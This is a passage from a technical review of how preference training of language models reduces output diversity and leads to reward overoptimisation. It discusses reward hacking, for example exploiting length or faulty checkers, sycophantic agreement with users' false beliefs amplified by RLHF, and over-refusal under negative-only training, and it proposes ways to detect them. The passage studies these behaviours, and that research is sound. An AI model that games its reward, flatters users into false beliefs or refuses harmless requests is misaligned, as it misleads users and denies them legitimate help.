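where $\Lambda$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. This formula covers the answers that the reference model can give. The gradient of the forward-penalised objective is not in general the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target.

In the two-answer example with a reward gap of 0.1, this optimum gives the better answer a probability of 71% at $\beta = 0.1$, 95% at 0.01 and 99.5% at 0.001. Both penalties produce near-certainty when $\beta$ is small enough. The usual account is still partly right about the direction, because at $\beta = 0.001$ the forward penalty leaves the other answer with 0.5% while the reverse penalty leaves it with almost nothing. When the rewards are equal, both penalties keep the reference model's ratio between the two answers.

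### Diversity after SFT and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues provided the early evidence from language models. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using a learned reward model and $\beta = 0.05$. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post had much lower semantic diversity and fewer distinct word sequences after PPO than after SFT, but NLI diversity hardly differed. GPT-4 still rated the PPO summaries higher.

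They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models. Each cell shows the score after SFT, then after RLHF.

| OPT size | Distinct word sequences within a post | Semantic diversity within a post | Semantic diversity across posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

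The largest model lost nearly all the variety among its summaries of the same post, but none of the variety across different posts. Kirk and colleagues present a small drop in variety across posts in the LLaMA results as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pulls answers to different prompts towards one style. The OPT results suggest that this effect was weak on summarisation, at least for larger models.

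Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 made summaries of the same post less diverse and generally worse. The formula for the optimum predicts more diversity, because a large $\beta$ should keep the model close to the more diverse SFT model. The runs with a high penalty therefore can't have ended near their optimum, and the paper doesn't explain why.

They also tested models trained to follow instructions and found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect the measures work poorly on long answers, so this result is weak evidence about chatbots.

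### Measurements on newer models

Karouzos and colleagues traced where Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, loses diversity. They compared 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The Think models reason before answering, and their SFT data came from two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the SFT version of Think and had further SFT on answers from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The table gives changes in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

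| Training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss occurred during SFT, which uses no negative gradient. DPO reduced diversity little in the Think models, whose outputs had already become less varied, and much more in the Instruct models. It even increased diversity slightly on some mathematics and coding tasks. The DPO datasets also differed, since the Instruct version added multi-turn conversations and preferences judged by GPT models. The comparison shows that DPO's effect on diversity varies, but because the datasets differed, it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

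RL-Zero's high figure also calls for caution, because its models trained on narrow rewards, such as those for mathematics or code, and the average includes tasks that these rewards did not target. On creative writing, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of the comparisons against it, so training had changed little there. Diversity can fall sharply where verifiable rewards apply directly. On GSM8K, the final stage of Instruct training removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

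### A preference for familiar text

If equally good answers keep their relative probabilities at the optimum, something else must explain why models trained on human preferences favour one joke or story so strongly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the labels contain a typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may prefer it even when it is no better. The paper models the reward as

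$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. For answers of equal true quality, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Without the bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the ratio stays the same. The bias breaks ties in favour of whatever was already most likely under the base model.

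The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The more helpful answer in each pair tended to have the higher log-probability per token under a base model. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

These figures are good evidence of a correlation. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the preference for likely text may be a preference for better text.

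The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimate uses the log-probability per token, whereas the formula for $\gamma$ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is twice as likely as the other under the base model. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives $\gamma = 6.7$, which makes the more likely answer about 100 times as likely as the other. If the answers have 100 tokens and the bias acts on the average per token, $\gamma$ is only 1.06 and the ratio stays close to 2. Severe collapse would then require a $\beta$ near 0.001.

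### Which objective leads to which failure

The strongest evidence links PPO with a learned reward to a loss of variety among good answers. Kirk and colleagues compared models before and after the reinforcement learning stage, so the drop must come from that stage. The evidence comes from one task and old models, but the formula for the optimum predicts the same result for any reward model that gives similar answers slightly different scores.

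In theory, DPO has the same optimum, so it should narrow output too. It may narrow it further, because its loss usually has no finite target and because of the squeezing effect. Karouzos and colleagues confirm that DPO can remove a substantial share of diversity, though SFT often removes more. Neither group trained DPO and PPO on the same data, so their results don't show which one narrows output more. DPO can also cause endless repetition, as Ren and Sutherland observed and *Gradient-Gated DPO* also reports.

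Gradient ascent tends to push models towards gibberish rather than mode collapse, and there is strong evidence that it ruins them. But the unlearning benchmarks don't measure diversity among good answers.

By contrast, the NSR results on mathematics are direct evidence that training only on negative samples can preserve useful variety, at least for Qwen models on problems with a checker.

Collapse to a single evasive reply is the least studied of the three failures. Negative training could plausibly cause it. A refusal breaks few rules, and a model that has already had safety training often gives it high probability, so refusals may become more likely when training penalises harmful answers. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, refusals could then become more likely on harmless ones too. But the clearest example in the unlearning experiments came from positive training,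 in models that DPO had taught to prefer "I don't know". A direct test would track the share of refusals on harmless prompts while training the same model with and without preferred answers.

### Remedies and their cost

One remedy changes the reward so that the optimum includes every good answer. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a quality threshold and picks the likeliest answer above it, $z$, as an anchor. Every answer above the threshold then gets the reward

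$$\bar r(x,y) = r(x,z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Inserting this into the formula for the optimal policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so all these answers become equally likely. In the 1-or-2 experiment, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often without making more mistakes.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave mixed results on open-ended chat prompts. RLOO, a version of REINFORCE, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other samples. The held-out reward comes from a reward model not used in training.

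| Training | Training reward | Held-out reward | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA lost little training reward and scored better on the held-out model, so its answers were not visibly worse here. It produced more distinct kinds of answer, although the gain for the reverse version is within the error margins. Semantic diversity stayed below the base model's level. MARA also relies on the threshold being right, because an unlikely answer that passes by mistake gets a larger bonus than a common one.

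*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure from reward maximisation, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. Taken literally, the average of this quantity is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{r(y)}{p(y)} = \sum_y r(y)$$

which is the same for every model that can give all the answers. The method can therefore work only if the gradient treats the division by $p(y)$ as a constant. Each outcome then ends up with a probability proportional to its reward, provided that rewards are not negative. This preserves variety but can be expensive in quality. A thousand mediocre answers with a reward of 0.1 would together be 100 times as likely as one excellent answer with a reward of 1.

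Other remedies leave the model unchanged. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts the model for five answers and their probabilities. The table shows semantic diversity in percent, averaged over several models.

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for more than half of the improvement on every task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that requesting probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, just asking for many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 92.8% with a plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. Both kinds of list also lowered quality for smaller models in the creative-writing tests.

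These results qualify the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes at inference time can't restore lost diversity. The only such change they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning, which did not restore it. Some variety evidently survives training and reappears when the prompt asks for several answers at once. In their study, the more varied SFT data used for the Instruct models also restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the first round of SFT had removed.

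### When less diversity is a fault

Training should reduce some kinds of diversity. A base model that gives six different results for one sum is more diverse than a model that always gives the right one. On GSM8K, Olmo 3's base model answered 56% of problems correctly and the Think model 93%. With 16 sampled answers per problem, both models got at least one right on 94% to 97% of problems. Training had removed mistakes without reducing the share of problems that the model could solve within 16 attempts.

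Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the diversity loss remained when they compared only correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from eliminating errors. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about format, 83% remained. An IFEval prompt can have many acceptable answers, and the trained models used fewer of them.

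In creative writing, training can improve individual stories while making them less varied as a group. Stories from the Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of comparisons against the base model's. But 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while 16 from the trained models contained about 2.6. The training therefore benefits someone who asks for one story, but may not benefit a publisher who collects thousands or a researcher who needs varied training data.

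The case for preserving diversity is strongest on questions where reasonable people disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think models lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. Such questions often have no single correct answer, so removing errors can't account for all the loss.

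## Reward hacking and overoptimisation during training

A model's outputs can stay varied and still get worse if it maximises a reward that only approximates quality, such as the score from a reward model trained on comparisons. Reward overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers true quality. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits the gap between the learned reward and true quality, such as padding answers because the reward model gives longer ones higher scores.

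### Reward and quality as the model drifts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a substitute for human judgement. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised GPT-3 models against them. They used either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward followed

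$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The table uses the invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning. It assumes that the learned reward equals $d$, because Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

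| KL divergence | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. By a KL divergence of about 150, the model is no better than at the start.

For any $a$ and $b$, the formula for reinforcement learning gives 85% of the peak gain at half the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance. In runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Stopping halfway to the peak therefore loses less of the gain than training for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak.

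Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which moves the peak to a much higher KL divergence. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak to 41. The size of the model being trained mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Noise in the learned reward explains only part of the gap between measured and real gains. If the learned reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the real share of the measured gain equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. With equal variances, half the gain is real. But quality would still rise with the learned reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward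 model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

A KL penalty did not fix this in their runs. It made the gold reward level off earlier but did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so it acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How many comparisons support how much drift

More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, so they should also allow more drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can achieve an average gain above

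$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, a model close to its starting point can't concentrate much on the best answers, which gives the term $K$. Second, $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the gain can't exceed the expected maximum of that many random rewards.

With $p = 0.01$, the second term is 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons, 7.6 for 100,000 and 9.9 for a million. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 to the useful KL budget, but the maximum gain rises by only 20% with the first increase and 14% with the second.

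Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$ and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation. Their theorem shows only that extra drift eventually stops helping. In the construction they use to show that the bound is nearly attainable, the learned reward is the average true reward given the labels, so maximising it harder can never lower expected quality. The theory therefore explains a plateau, but a decline in quality must come from systematic errors in the reward model.

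Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest gold reward reached with the 0.6-billion-parameter model fitted a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger models without label noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The fits do not cover the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks.

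The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Their results are therefore of limited use for setting a KL budget in PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

The timing of the comparisons may matter as much as their number. If developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. In the example above, reaching the original peak distance in two rounds instead of one would raise the gain there from 1.8 to 3.0. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together.

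### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its quality curves have the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO, IPO and SLiC on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the TL;DR summaries. SLiC's loss falls as the gap between the implicit rewards widens, and is zero once the gap reaches a fixed margin. Each method was run with seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

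For all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest, performed worst and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimisation. This fits IPO's finite target for the gap, although SLiC also stops at a fixed margin and behaved much like DPO.

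With a small $\beta$, which allows a lot of drift, the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their highest win rate after about 25% of one pass over the data, then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers evaluated only a few evenly spaced checkpoints, but it came well before the end of the standard one-pass run.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't identify the exact formula.

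Overoptimisation was hard to detect from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. For IPO, there was a weak relationship across all the models, but not among models of the same size. Moderate likelihood displacement (a fall in the probability of the preferred answers) was associated with better summaries, but larger falls were associated with worse ones.

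Length is one feature that DPO exploits. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models wrote longer and longer answers during training, although their win rate eventually stopped improving. In their own test, answer length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for smaller models and for models with a tighter KL constraint. A high $\beta$ therefore limits total drift from the reference model but may leave the model relying more on simple features such as length. A length penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation.

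### Why unseen answers are free to rise

A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference model. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C with anything. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C the remaining 98%, however bad C is.

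Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using conflicting labels as their example. The result also holds when the labels don't conflict, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers.

They also trained a small recurrent network with SFT on one sequence of actions, then on a single preference for that sequence over another. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability. IPO's finite target doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the gap between the two training sequences.

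In RLHF, the model also produces answers unlike the training data, but the reward model scores them during training. These scores may be wrong, and researchers can detect the errors by giving the same answers to a better judge. Offline DPO never samples such answers during training, so a developer who looks only at the training pairs won't see them.

### Adapting the KL restraint to each pair

One response to overoptimisation is to vary $\beta$ during training. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose $\varepsilon$-DPO, which chooses between three values for each pair:

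$$\frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta, \qquad \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The method estimates how a model trained with a slightly weaker or stronger restraint would rate the two answers. It does so by combining the token logits of the current model, $f_\theta$, with those of the reference model, $f_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{weaker: } (1+\varepsilon)f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}} \qquad\qquad \text{stronger: } (1-\varepsilon)f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$$

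The estimate needs no extra pass through either model because DPO already computes both sets of logits. The method lowers $\beta$ for a pair if the log-ratio between the preferred and rejected answers rises steadily from the stronger restraint to the weaker one, raises $\beta$ if the log-ratio falls steadily, and otherwise leaves $\beta$ unchanged. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step, so small changes accumulate. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lowering $\beta$ for every pair over a hundred steps would reduce it from 0.1 to 0.037.

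On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\varepsilon$-DPO won 46.4% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, compared with 40.3% for DPO. Periodically updating the reference model, another way to relax the restraint, reached 43.5%. The gain was smaller for Mistral-7B on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where $\varepsilon$-DPO raised the score from 16.3% to 17.2% and another method reached 22.6%. Lee and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier papers instead of rerunning them.

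In a separate test on Anthropic-HH with four starting values of $\beta$, $\varepsilon$-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO, with less KL divergence than the methods that update the reference model. These results suggest that it balances drift and quality better, but they don't show that it prevents overoptimisation. The rule relaxes the restraint when doing so would separate a training pair more clearly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that success on training pairs is a poor predictor of the quality of new answers. A held-out test is still needed to find where quality peaks.

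### When the labels reward agreement

In the experiments with gold reward models, the labels were correct by definition, and the learned reward was an imperfect copy of the gold reward. Human labels, however, can themselves reward the wrong feature. A common example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

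Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the problem from the labels to the trained model. Let $p$ be the share of answers from the starting model that endorse a false belief. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, this share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Suppose that the starting model agrees 30% of the time and that every agreeing answer has a reward 0.1 higher than every correcting one. The optimal model agrees 54% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 76% with $\beta = 0.05$. A starting model that agrees only 1% of the time rises to 2.7% and 6.9%. Knowledge that holds up against the user's opinion therefore gives some protection.

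Whether the reward favours agreement depends on how strongly annotators prefer each kind of answer as well as how often. If they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall. However, the average log-odds of choosing agreement are slightly negative, so a reward model that fits these preferences exactly gives correcting answers a higher average reward.

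Shapira and colleagues measured the bias towards sycophancy in existing reward models by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling chose sycophantic answers more often on those prompts and less often on the others. Because only the number of samples changed, this is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whichever preference the reward model already has. However, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the answers to agree with or correct the user, so the measured bias may differ for answers it would write without that instruction.

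More comparisons from annotators with the same bias would not help, since the reward model would only learn the bias more accurately. Testing on held-out preferences from the same annotators would not reveal the problem either. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, but they did not train a model with it. The correction needs a reliable detector of such agreement, and a model trained with it could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

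### What negative labels leave open

An objective that only penalises bad answers has a different loophole, since any answer that avoids the penalty counts as a success. For example, models have been shown to produce gibberish after gradient ascent, while the loss improves and the penalised answers disappear from the output. In a milder case, the image generator in *SafeDiffusion-R1* became safer under a purely negative reward but lost image quality.

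Over-refusal is plausible but less well documented. In the D2O experiments, training on bad answers alone made Alpaca-7B less harmful but less helpful. Either more refusals or worse answers could explain both changes.

Labelling errors could give a model an especially strong incentive to refuse. Suppose that the starting model's answers to a sensitive question are 60% harmful, 30% refusals and 10% safe and helpful, and that each flagged answer gets a reward of −1. If annotators flag only the harmful answers, the optimum of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$ has almost no harmful answers, 75% refusals and 25% helpful answers. If they also wrongly flag one in five helpful answers, refusals become the only answers that are never penalised, and their share at the optimum rises to 96%.

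Unlabelled bad answers can also gain probability. Razin and colleagues showed that DPO training on pairs of refusals made models comply with unsafe requests. The same could happen under a negative-only objective, which has no preferred answer to absorb some of the probability, but they did not test one.

In mathematics, the checker determines which answers are penalised. Deng and colleagues found that GRPO penalised answers that had the right result in the wrong format. A checker that accepts wrong answers creates a more direct opportunity for reward hacking. If 60% of a model's answers are rejected, 30% are correct and 10% are wrong but accepted, eliminating the rejected answers raises the share of accepted wrong answers from 10% to 25%, even if training never rewards them. NSR protects against this no better than PSR, because their average gradients are the same. Shapira and colleagues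 regard such checker errors as specification failures, in which the program rewards something other than what its developers intended.

### Telling convergence from overoptimisation

A fast method can look better only because it reaches the peak sooner. Suppose two methods follow the reward curve from the first table, but one covers two units of $d$ per 100 steps and the other covers one. After 200 steps, the faster method has a gold reward of 1.78 and the slower one 1.45. After 600 steps, the faster method has fallen to 0.07, while the slower one is at 1.70. The faster method has the higher learned reward throughout. A comparison at a fixed step can therefore favour either method, even though their best checkpoints are equally good.

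Loss or reward can level off after quality has peaked, so a plateau alone does not show that training has succeeded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends evaluating the final system with human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The right test depends on the suspected failure.

| Suspected failure | Signal that can keep improving | Held-out measure |
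|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reward model | learned reward | quality according to people or an independent judge |
| Length exploitation | learned reward, raw win rate | length-controlled win rate |
| Sycophancy | approval by similar annotators | accuracy when the user states a false belief |
| Over-refusal | share of harmless answers | refusals on harmless requests |
| Faulty checker | share of answers accepted | audit of accepted and rejected answers |

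Developers can also use such a measure to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when a detector signalled reward hacking substantially improved RLHF with a standard reward model on Llama2-7B, and worked better than a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the results, but the researchers also used it to identify hacking, so the two judgements are not fully independent.

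*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and keeping the best checkpoint. In the paper's tests, 98% of the runs this rule stopped were reward-hacking runs, and it caught 99% of all such runs. A rule that stopped when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of them and also stopped a quarter of the healthy runs.

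These figures come from simulated training runs. Zhang and colleagues programmed the hacking runs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline, while the healthy runs kept improving. A real run may plateau instead. If its true quality stays level over six evaluations with independent noise, the measured score will fall twice in a row about half the time by chance. Stopping then does little harm unless the model would have improved later, but the two falls are not evidence of hacking.

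How often runs are evaluated also matters. The simulation evaluated each run after every 15% of training, and checking only every 30% saved almost no compute. Even the 15% interval would be too long for the DPO runs that peaked after about a quarter of the data, because the rule would not stop them until roughly halfway through.

Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score also introduces a small amount of overoptimisation. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. An unbiased estimate of its quality requires a second test set that was not used to choose it.
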